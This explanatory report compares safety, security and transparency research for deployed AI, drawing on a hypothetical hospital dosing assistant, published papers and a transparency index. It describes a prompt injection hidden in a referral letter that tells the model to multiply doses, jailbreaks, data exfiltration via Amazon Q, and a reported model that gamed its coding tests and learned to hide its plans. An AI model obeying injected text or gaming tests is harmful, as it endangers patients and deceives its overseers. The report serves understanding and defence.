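# Safety, security and transparency as research goals for deployed AI systems, and how they trade off

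## What safety, security and transparency mean for a deployed AI system

An AI system combines one or more AI models with the software that makes them usable, such as a chat window or a link to a database. Deployment begins when people outside the team that built the system start to rely on it. Research on deployed systems has three goals, which are safety, security and transparency. Safety means that the system does not cause harm through its own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. Security means that the system, its models and its data withstand deliberate attack, theft and manipulation. Transparency means that people outside the developer can learn how the developer built and manages the system, and how the system behaves. The developer is the company or institution that trains a model and decides how to release it.

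A deployed AI system is safe if it does not harm anyone in ordinary use, secure if it withstands people who try to make it fail, and transparent if outsiders can find out whether it is safe and secure.

Safety, security and transparency can fail separately, as an imaginary hospital assistant shows. Nurses type questions to a language model, which looks up the patient's record and any letters on file and replies with a dose. If a nurse asks about a child and the assistant gives the adult dose, that is a safety failure, since nobody attacked the system. In another case, the file contains a referral letter in which someone has hidden a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to multiply the dose by ten. The nurse cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the letter and follows it. This is a security failure, which researchers call a prompt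 injection. If a wrong dose harms a patient and nobody outside the developer can establish why, that is a transparency failure. The hospital has the answer on the screen but no test results, and the regulator does not know whether the developer had seen the error before release. It is still a transparency failure if the developer's engineers understand the fault.

A few more terms recur in work on all three goals. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which nobody can recall once they are released. Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Many models write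 intermediate text before they answer, and an overseer can read this reasoning text, or chain of thought, as well as the answer.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. The term comes from cybersecurity, where it has a stricter meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a cybersecurity red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Some AI red-teaming is closer to stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to uncover unknown failures. The paper warns that using such terms loosely can create false assurance. A hospital manager who reads "red-teamed" in the stricter sense will believe that the developer tested its defences this way, when it may not have.

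### Separating safety from security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intentional. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Security preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without authority) and availability (the system keeps running).

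Their example comes from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message *m′* he receives, and if CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, he knows there was an error in transmission. But if an adversary, Eve, gains access to the line, she can change the message and send it with a recomputed checksum, and Bob's check will pass. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* shared with Bob. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a matching code for her altered message. The checksum works against noise but not against Eve, even if both do the same damage to the message, because Eve can adapt to the check.

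In the hospital example, too, a developer can reduce wrong doses for children by running the assistant on many ordinary prescriptions and counting the errors. But that count is almost useless for judging the risk from the letter with the white text, because its author can keep trying until some wording works. Lin and colleagues break such an attack into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Here the asset is the dosing advice, the adversary is whoever wrote the hidden line, and the vulnerability is the model's failure to distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow.

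*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, distinguishes security, which protects the AI system from threats and unauthorised access, from safety, which protects users, society and the environment from the system. It defines a security *vulnerability* as a flaw that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety *hazard* as unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design".

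The two papers agree on the easy cases, treating the child's dose as a safety matter and the hidden line as a security matter, but they disagree about misuse. Suppose an employee words a request to get past the assistant's safeguards and learn how to poison someone. For Lin and colleagues, the intent makes this a security matter. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list misuse among the things safety work should prevent. But they also say that a model breaches confidentiality when it reveals non-public information that could cause widespread damage, so a recipe for a mass poisoning would count as a security matter.

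Their definition of a hazard also, oddly, leaves out harm from uses that the model card excludes. They want developers to state a model's intent and scope in this card, which is similar to a system card, and they expect developers to close as invalid any report about an excluded use. If the card rules out prescriptions for children, the child's overdose does not count as a hazard. Their general description of safety is wider and includes harm from use "intended or not". The wider description is better because nurses will ask about children even if the card excludes them.

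Sidhpurwala and colleagues also claim that vulnerabilities are static, while hazards are dynamic. A vulnerability exists from the moment someone codes it into the software or the model, even if nobody discovers it until later. A hazard may surface at release or years later, because a model's output can fluctuate and society's view of what is harmful changes.

The hospital assistant supports this claim only in part. The weakness behind the white-text attack existed from the day of release, but it could do no damage until the hospital let the assistant read letters from outside. Sidhpurwala and colleagues partly concede this when they note that AI flaws tend to show in how people use a model. In their example, a model can generate unsafe images, but the application using it has no vulnerability because it never asks for images. The adult dose was wrong for the child from the first day, regardless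 of any shift in social expectations. Their account would better fit a dose that became wrong when doctors revised a guideline, or a remark about patients that a ward once tolerated and no longer does. The claim therefore describes offensive or biased output well, but not dosing errors. Sidhpurwala and colleagues call for immediate response to vulnerabilities and describe hazards as more long-term in nature, but a hospital should not respond more slowly to overdoses.

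### Two senses of transparency

Neither paper defines transparency, and they use the word for different things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* uses it for insight into a model's workings. It lists transparency beside interpretability as a part of safety research, and names techniques such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to an output. Sidhpurwala and colleagues mostly mean disclosure about the developer's practice: model cards with fuller entries on intended use, scope, evaluation and governance, and references to safety or security audits.

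Insight into the model and disclosure by the developer can exist without each other. A developer could publish every test it ran and still not know why the assistant gave this child that dose. Researchers can probe the internals of an open-weight model and never learn what the developer saw in testing and decided to ignore. After an accident, investigators need both. They may learn from examining the model whether the number came from the hidden line or from a misread body weight, and from the developer's records whether anyone had seen the problem before. Reasoning text is a form of insight into the model, but it is still output, and a model can write down a reason that had little to do with its answer.

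The right amount of disclosure depends on the audience. The nurse needs to know what the assistant is for and when to distrust it, in a form she can absorb during a shift. A researcher needs access to the model and enough detail to repeat a test. A regulator needs test records and incident files, and can receive them in confidence. The public mostly needs to know whether such systems are hurting people and who is responsible. A developer can therefore show a regulator information that it withholds from everyone else. Sidhpurwala and colleagues allow for this in their plan for disputed hazard reports. An independent panel may request the developer's data, and the panel and developer then judge together whether it is too sensitive to show to the person who filed the report.

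*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) treats transparency as necessary for public trust in secure systems and AI, and notes that security researchers did not always consider openness good practice. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports from earlier literature that transparency correlates with user trust, and that a lack of procedures for investigating incidents limits trust. Trust is a weak measure of success, since people can trust a bad system. The lack of investigation procedures is more serious, because without them nobody can work out what happened in an incident, even with a long system card.

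Transparency can also reduce security. Lin and colleagues note that the explanations that help an engineer debug a model may also reveal its weaknesses to an attacker.

### Why the boundaries are in dispute

The hidden line in the referral letter is a security breach because someone manipulated the system, and also a safety failure because the nurse received ten times the right dose. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety work as addressing the undesirable consequences of AI failures, and security work as protecting particular components, properties or functions. On this account, the two terms describe different stages of one event, and security is often a precondition for safety.

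Safety and security also overlap in the rules a system follows. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a business that requires approval for refunds above $50. Either an attacker or an honest mistake can cause a breach of that rule, so whether it counts as a safety or a security requirement depends on which source of risk one has in mind. Similarly, a hospital rule that a pharmacist must approve any dose above the usual maximum would catch both accidental overdoses and those introduced by an attacker.

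Intent is a less helpful test when the threat comes from the AI itself. Lin and colleagues file misaligned goals under safety, since no human attacker is involved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts containing and controlling potentially malicious AI agents (systems that act with some independence) as security work. The same problem therefore falls under both fields, and the practical difference is in what engineers assume. If they cannot rule out that an agent will work around their controls, they should plan for a deliberate adversary rather than random faults.

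The meanings of "safety" and "security" have also broadened. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so the same assistant could count as safe in a ward where its errors are rare and minor, and unsafe in another. In AI, they argue, the concept has spread outwards to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress. Security now covers much more than resistance to inputs crafted to fool a model, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that some recent usage extends it to national security strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it narrowly,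 as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. It is not clear that a line of white text in a letter qualifies, since the person who wrote it did not break into any system.

Companies and surveys also classify these concerns in their own ways. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes accountability in security. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), NVIDIA puts bias and hallucination (fluent but false output) under safety and misuse under security. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' definitions but groups topics by shared defences, pairing safety with robustness and security with privacy.

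Chinese technical writing has long used a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, which suggests guarding, for security. Zhao's concern is how people review systems. In a hypothetical example, a developer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, which claims that a self-driving car has a mitigation for every hazard the engineers identified. An attacker defeats that claim by getting past the signature check on software updates and changing a threshold in the car's perception system. Reviewers who see only "an *anquan* problem" may ask for a better hazard analysis without asking who might attack the car or whether the signature check works. Zhao documents no actual review that failed in this way. English has separate words, and the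 British government considered the difference important enough to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Even so, Cisco's report finds that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define the terms inconsistently.

Whether a problem is labelled safety or security affects who funds work on it and who has to fix it. Lin and colleagues argue that funding agencies and foundations need the distinction to decide which risks to pay for. Lawmakers need it to match the remedy to the risk: testing before release for safety, cybersecurity standards and incident response for security. Within a company, the label determines which team takes the problem. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that people who report a fault often cannot tell which kind they have found, so the developer may have to decide, and it has an interest in the result. The nurse who reports a tenfold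 overdose knows only the number on her screen. A developer that classes the overdose as a model error has to fix the model, whereas one that classes it as an attack may tell the hospital to screen its letters.

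## What each of the three research agendas studies and measures

Whether researchers classify a fault as a safety, security or transparency problem also determines how they study it and what they count as a finding. If a hospital's AI assistant gives wrong doses, a safety researcher counts how often this happens in ordinary use. A security researcher looks for a letter that someone could use to cause a wrong dose deliberately, and a transparency researcher asks whether the hospital could have learned of the risk before it bought the assistant.

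### Safety research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. It divides technical safety research into assessment (estimating how likely and how severe a harm is), development (building systems that behave as intended) and control (monitoring systems in use and intervening when needed). It does not cover policy research.

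For development, they borrow a sequence from safety engineering. A specification states the desired behaviour, validation checks that the specification is the right one, and verification checks that the system meets it. Suppose the hospital assistant's specification requires every dose to suit the patient's age and weight but omits kidney function. The assistant could pass verification and still harm patients with failing kidneys. Testing against the specification would not reveal this failure of validation.

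Alignment, the best-known topic in this area, is commonly defined as matching an AI's goals, values and behaviour to what its makers intend. Song and colleagues observe that scientists largely cannot tell what coherent goals or values a current model has, if any, so most alignment research deals with behaviour alone. Even behaviour is hard to specify, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions. In one documented case, a model exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

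Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended when circumstances change. The change may be innocent, such as a prescription in an unfamiliar format, or it may be an input designed to make the system fail. Song and colleagues include such attacks in their map of safety research, but they label the testing of these attacks as security.

Assessment includes tests of dangerous capability, which measure what a system could do if misused or left unsupervised. Researchers test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, supply knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, manipulate people, or do AI research by itself. They also test propensity, meaning how likely the system is to use such abilities. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the AI and another without it, and the difference in their results is used to estimate how much the AI would help a malicious user.

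A capability test that finds something is much more informative than one that finds nothing. Song and colleagues cite a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. In 2025 they judged that existing tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

They also describe three weaknesses in the measurement itself, each with its own remedy. A test lacks internal validity if it measures skill at taking tests rather than the ability in question. It lacks external validity if the result does not hold in real use, as when a developer tests a dosing assistant on tidy textbook cases and a hospital runs it on hurried notes. It lacks construct validity if the behaviour researchers chose to count is a poor stand-in for an abstract quality such as deception. Tests of a model's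 "values", for instance, can give very different results after simple changes to the experimental design.

Safety research therefore usually produces a rate or a level of ability, measured under stated conditions. A developer may compare it with a risk threshold set in advance or use it as evidence in a safety case. Formal verification would give a stronger result, a proof that a system meets its specification under given assumptions, but Song and colleagues report that nobody can yet apply it to the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

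### Security research

Security research starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists five sources of trouble in a typical deployment: the company that runs the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, the material that users feed into it, and the outside systems it consults. Any one of these can make the whole system misbehave. For the hospital assistant, they would be the developer, the websites that supplied training text, the staff, the referral letters and perhaps an online drug database.

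The next step is to say what the attacker would damage. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* applies the traditional properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI:

- Confidentiality covers training data, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and users' conversations. Attackers have recovered passages of training data word for word from commercial chatbots. One researcher used a prompt injection to make Amazon's business assistant Q produce a link that sent the chat history to an attacker's server when a user clicked it.
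- Integrity covers the model's behaviour and the data behind it. An attacker can slip false examples into the training data, alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it, or word a request so that the model ignores its safeguards, which is called a jailbreak.
- Availability suffers when an attacker floods the service with requests, or sends inputs built to use as much energy and time as possible.

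On this view, a broken safeguard is a security failure even if no harm follows. Critics of jailbreak research point out that jailbroken models often give naive and impractical bomb-making instructions. Qi and colleagues (2024) reply that the safeguard is worth protecting in itself, since later models will be able to give more dangerous answers. That justifies the research, but it also means that a successful jailbreak is not by itself a measure of danger to anyone.

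Protecting model weights from theft requires different methods. In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identify 38 distinct ways to attack them and estimate which are feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. From this they derive five security levels, each with a preliminary benchmark for the protections it would need.

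Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at level 1 can at best fend off amateurs, while level 3 concerns cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into requirements, describes it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The word "plausibly" is fair because a developer cannot commission a real state operation to test its protections, so it has to base any claim to have reached level 5 largely on comparing them with the benchmark.

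RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights, which are a digital file that a company can lock away, because they can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report lists 44 ways to attack them and proposes five further security levels. RAND calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

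The standard measure of attacks on a model's behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The rate means little unless readers also know which attacks the researchers tried, how many tries they allowed for each target, and who judged success. For example, suppose an attack works on 5% of tries and the tries are independent. An attacker who gets 20 tries has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. One laboratory could therefore correctly report a success rate of 5% for this attack, and another 64%.

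A measured success rate also reflects only the attacks that were tested, and a cleverer attack may succeed more often. Qi and colleagues therefore describe security evaluation as more binary than safety evaluation, with researchers often largely discounting a defence once a single adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) gets past it. Rescorla reports that current best practice for AI agents is to go further by assuming that the model will misbehave and concentrating on limiting the damage it can do.

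### Why a safety result is not a security result

Safety and security researchers can test the same model on the same task and still be unable to use each other's results. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the tests' different assumptions. Safety tests assume that failures are accidents, whose frequency researchers can estimate with enough data, while security tests assume an adversary who adapts.

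The two assumptions lead to different mathematical problems. Write *θ* for the model's weights, *x* for an input and *L*(*θ*, *x*) for the harm done when the model handles that input. A developer who wants to reduce accidents tries to make the average harm small over the inputs that users are expected to send, a distribution *D*:

minimise over *θ*: the average of *L*(*θ*, *x*) for *x* drawn from *D*

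A developer who expects an attacker has to make the greatest harm small over the whole set *A* of inputs the attacker could send:

minimise over *θ*: the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x*) for *x* in *A*

A very rare input hardly affects the average, but it can determine the maximum. Common methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests improve the average. The developer collects many examples of prohibited requests and trains the model to refuse them. This works well for people who ask in similar words, but an attacker will look for wordings the examples don't cover.

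Suppose that a dosing assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* = 1/10,000 on each independent attempt. A nurse who asks one question has a 0.01% chance of seeing the failure. The chance that *n* attempts all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A nurse who asks 1,000 questions in a year has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a hospital whose staff ask 10,000 questions, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. So even without an attacker, the hospital should expect a failure that nearly every individual user will regard as a rare accident, simply because its staff ask so many questions.

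By the same formula, a developer who runs 10,000 independent trials has a 37% chance of missing this failure. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the developer would still see no failures about 5% of the time, so 10,000 trials without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, with roughly 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the developer tested on adult wards and the hospital uses the assistant for children, *p* will be different.

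An attacker can cause a rare failure deliberately. Suppose the dangerous answer comes from a particular phrase that appears in one ordinary letter in 10,000. Then *p* is 1/10,000 for the hospital's honest correspondents but close to 1 for an attacker who knows the phrase, because he will put it in every letter. Qi and colleagues make the same point with a fault that accidents would trigger one time in a million but an attacker could trigger every time. An attacker who doesn't yet know the phrase can learn from each failed attempt, so his attempts are not independent and he will usually need fewer than the formula implies. Once he finds the phrase, he can publish it, and thousands of people with no skill can use it.

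These numbers also show why halving *p* helps safety much more than security. It halves the expected number of accidents, so about half as many patients receive a wrong dose. But an attacker who guesses at random then needs 20,000 guesses on average instead of 10,000, which is hardly an obstacle if a program makes each guess for a fraction of a penny.

Conversely, a safeguard that attackers can defeat may still improve safety. Qi and colleagues argue that the safeguards of trained models reduce accidental harm even though researchers have repeatedly broken them. They therefore disagree with researchers who conclude that such safeguards are useless. They cite earlier work on image recognition, in which a defence that attackers had already defeated still made a classifier more reliable on images with ordinary blur and noise. A watermark in AI-generated text similarly helps honest readers recognise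 machine-written text, even though a determined forger can remove it by rewriting the text.

Making a system more secure can make it less safe. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks designed to defeat it. This improves the model's worst-case performance, but researchers have found that it can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital would have to decide whether protection from a rare forged letter is worth more errors on genuine ones.

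The contrast between accidents and adversaries describes how the two fields developed, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area, such as people who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Rescorla adds users who unknowingly ask for something the designers meant to forbid, and users who rephrase an innocent request because the system wrongly refused it. Safety researchers have also taken up adversarial testing, as the Singapore map shows. But a report that uses only the word "safety" leaves doubt about what the developer tested. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the AI. The US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it still had to issue separate guidance to make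 sure that they considered cybersecurity.

### Transparency research

Transparency researchers study what outsiders can find out about a system and whether that information is good enough to act on. Transparency can mean disclosure by the developer or insight into the model, and researchers use different methods to study each.

Work on disclosure begins with system cards, model cards, technical reports, usage policies and incident records. Researchers propose what these documents should contain, then check what developers have published. In a disclosure index, researchers score many companies using the same list of questions.

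Interpretability provides insight into the model, and Song and colleagues also list it among the ways to verify that a system meets its specification. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model represents concepts internally. For example, they might look for the internal pattern that corresponds to deception and try altering it. Explainability methods, such as SHAP, trace an output to features of the input. Song and colleagues regard current explainability methods as often unreliable. They also set a demanding standard for mechanistic methods, which should find and fix flaws better than techniques that treat the model as a black box. Researchers also study monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning text and actions.

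Access determines how much of this outsiders can do, and open weights allow the most. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that partial access also helps. If a service returns the probability scores behind its outputs, outsiders can compute standard measures of accuracy that they cannot compute from the outputs alone.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

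The most detailed measure of disclosure is an annual index of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help search.

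Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, for a maximum score of 100. The indicators follow the supply chain of a model:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, mitigations (measures to reduce the risks) and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, including usage figures, monitoring, policies and accountability.

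Two researchers separately scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Model scored | Open weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
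| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Index team | 18 |
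| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Index team | 14 |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta both 28 and 31. Only the higher figures fit the published average of 40.69. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from the paper's average of 29 for the pair and its count of the indicators on which they differ.

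Companies disclosed least about what goes into their models. On average, they earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model and 17.8 of 36 for its use. Mistral and Midjourney earned no upstream points, while IBM earned all 34. Wan and colleagues identify industry-wide reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits over copyright in training data, but they take the wide range of scores as a sign that companies can choose how much to disclose.

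The risk indicators bear most directly on safety. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their model can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated its risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. Eight companies listed the mitigations they had applied after initial training, and three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well these worked. None disclosed a mitigation test that outsiders could reproduce. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memory.

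The other nine may also have run tests. The count of four excludes any company that tested a model privately or published its results some weeks after release. A customer deciding on release day whether to use the model would still have no results to consult, much as if the company had run no tests.

Security scored somewhat better, with eight companies describing how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe a company can give the level of detail this indicator requires with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both earned the point, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

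The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but much of the drop in 2025 comes from changes to the index itself. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. The 2025 edition also scored four companies that the 2024 edition had not (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). They averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average is 49.

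There is still good evidence of a decline at particular companies. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The most convincing evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell partly because the index first scored an open-weight model and later a closed one.

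Scores varied widely among companies that released their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30.

A company can earn a high score by answering the questions, even if its answers are not reassuring. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation by publishing results such as 0.81 out of 1 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better, and it would have earned the same point with 0.4. In some cases a company can earn a point by stating that it does not have the information and naming the party that does. Every indicator has equal weight, so publishing the terms of use, which all 13 companies did, counts as much as testing for risks before release, which is far harder and matters more to a patient.

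The score also partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not, because they could supply facts that no outsider would find. Wan and colleagues add that companies which decline to report may be more secretive in general. The method does not verify that the companies' statements are true. The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025, so they are of little use for judging models released since.

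A hospital choosing an assistant could therefore take IBM's score of 95 as a reason to expect IBM to answer its questions, but not as a reason to expect fewer wrong doses or better resistance to a forged letter, because the index doesn't measure either.

### The three agendas side by side

| | Safety | Security | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary assumed | Usually none: faults arise in ordinary use | A person or organisation that adapts to the defences | No attacker, but a developer that may have reasons to withhold information |
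| Evidence | Failure rates on representative inputs, capability tests, uplift studies, field data | Working attacks, attack success rates, protections compared with what attackers can do | Published documents, answers to a fixed list of questions, findings about a model's internals |
| Typical output | A risk estimate, a safety case, a decision about a threshold | A threat model, a report of a vulnerability, a security level | A system card, an index score, an explanation of a behaviour |
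| Main audience | Developers and regulators who decide on release | Engineers who defend the system and its weights | Customers, outside researchers, regulators and the public |

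## When publishing information helps attackers more than defenders

A disclosure index counts every published fact in a company's favour, but attackers can read the same documents as customers and regulators. Suppose the developer of the hospital assistant publishes the exact hidden line that made its model multiply doses by ten. Other developers could test their models against it, but attackers could also paste it into a letter. Publication reduces harm only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Cryptographers argued about this in the nineteenth century and software engineers have argued about it for decades, so AI developers can draw on some of their answers, though not all of them apply to AI.

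### The case against relying on secrecy

Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The best known is that the cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy captures it. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines that make up the system, and he had no objection to secret keys. An army may lose a codebook in any engagement where an officer carries one, so it can trust a secret system only to its most senior commanders. Alice's message authentication code follows the same principle, since Eve may know the rule but not the key.

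The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used" (quoted in Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*).

Kerckhoffs also published attacks on ciphers that French military experts recommended. He had reason to doubt the experts, since a staff officer had once decoded a dispatch to the war ministry in a few hours without the key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, present his essay as an early defence of publishing attacks. Kerckhoffs believed that officers would stop making dangerous mistakes with ciphers only once they had learned to break them. Gantmann and Akhawe add that people who cite his principle often forget that he also required correspondents to be able to change the key at will.

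*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. A defender can use different keys in different places, so one lost key exposes little. If the key is random, the defender can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but nobody can calculate how long someone will take to work out a hidden design. Most of what an AI developer might keep secret lacks at least one of these advantages. The developer cannot calculate how long attackers will need to find a wording that gets past a trained refusal. If someone steals the model's weights, the stolen copy keeps working whatever the developer changes afterwards.

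### Swire's conditions for disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to reconcile two slogans. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan of the Second World War held that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a legal scholar, thinks that each is right under certain conditions. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing them to a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by alerting them or teaching them a repair. This gives four cases, shown here with simple examples:

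| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the design of an encryption method |
| Much help to attackers | Military: the position of land mines | Information sharing: details of an attack that many companies must guard against |

Armies keep military secrets partly because they have no alternative. As CITP puts it, nobody can encrypt a troopship, so its route has to stay secret.

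Secrecy works best against a first attack. A soldier who steps on a hidden mine learns its position too late, but a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly and learn from each failure. According to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a Shostack + Friends blog post about a draft of Swire's article, Swire uses a variable *L* for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and he rates his variables only as high or low. For a chatbot, *L* is high because anyone with an account can try many wordings and read every reply.

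Swire also finds that disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties use a system, nobody can contact only the friendly ones, and no central authority can make them install a repair. Open-weight models meet these conditions because their developers do not know who holds copies. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for everyone without telling the public why. Swire's account therefore gives more reason to publish a flaw in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, provided the open-weight model's users can do something about it.

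Evidence from software contradicts the open-source assumption that disclosure hardly helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of their potential targets. This is a good reason not to publish everything at once, but it does not show that silence would have been better, because the comparison included no undisclosed flaws.

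### Why the balance may differ for AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics who published similar models also drew on software security, arguing that malicious people could build their own anyway and that defenders needed the models to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these ideas suit software flaws but may not suit AI.

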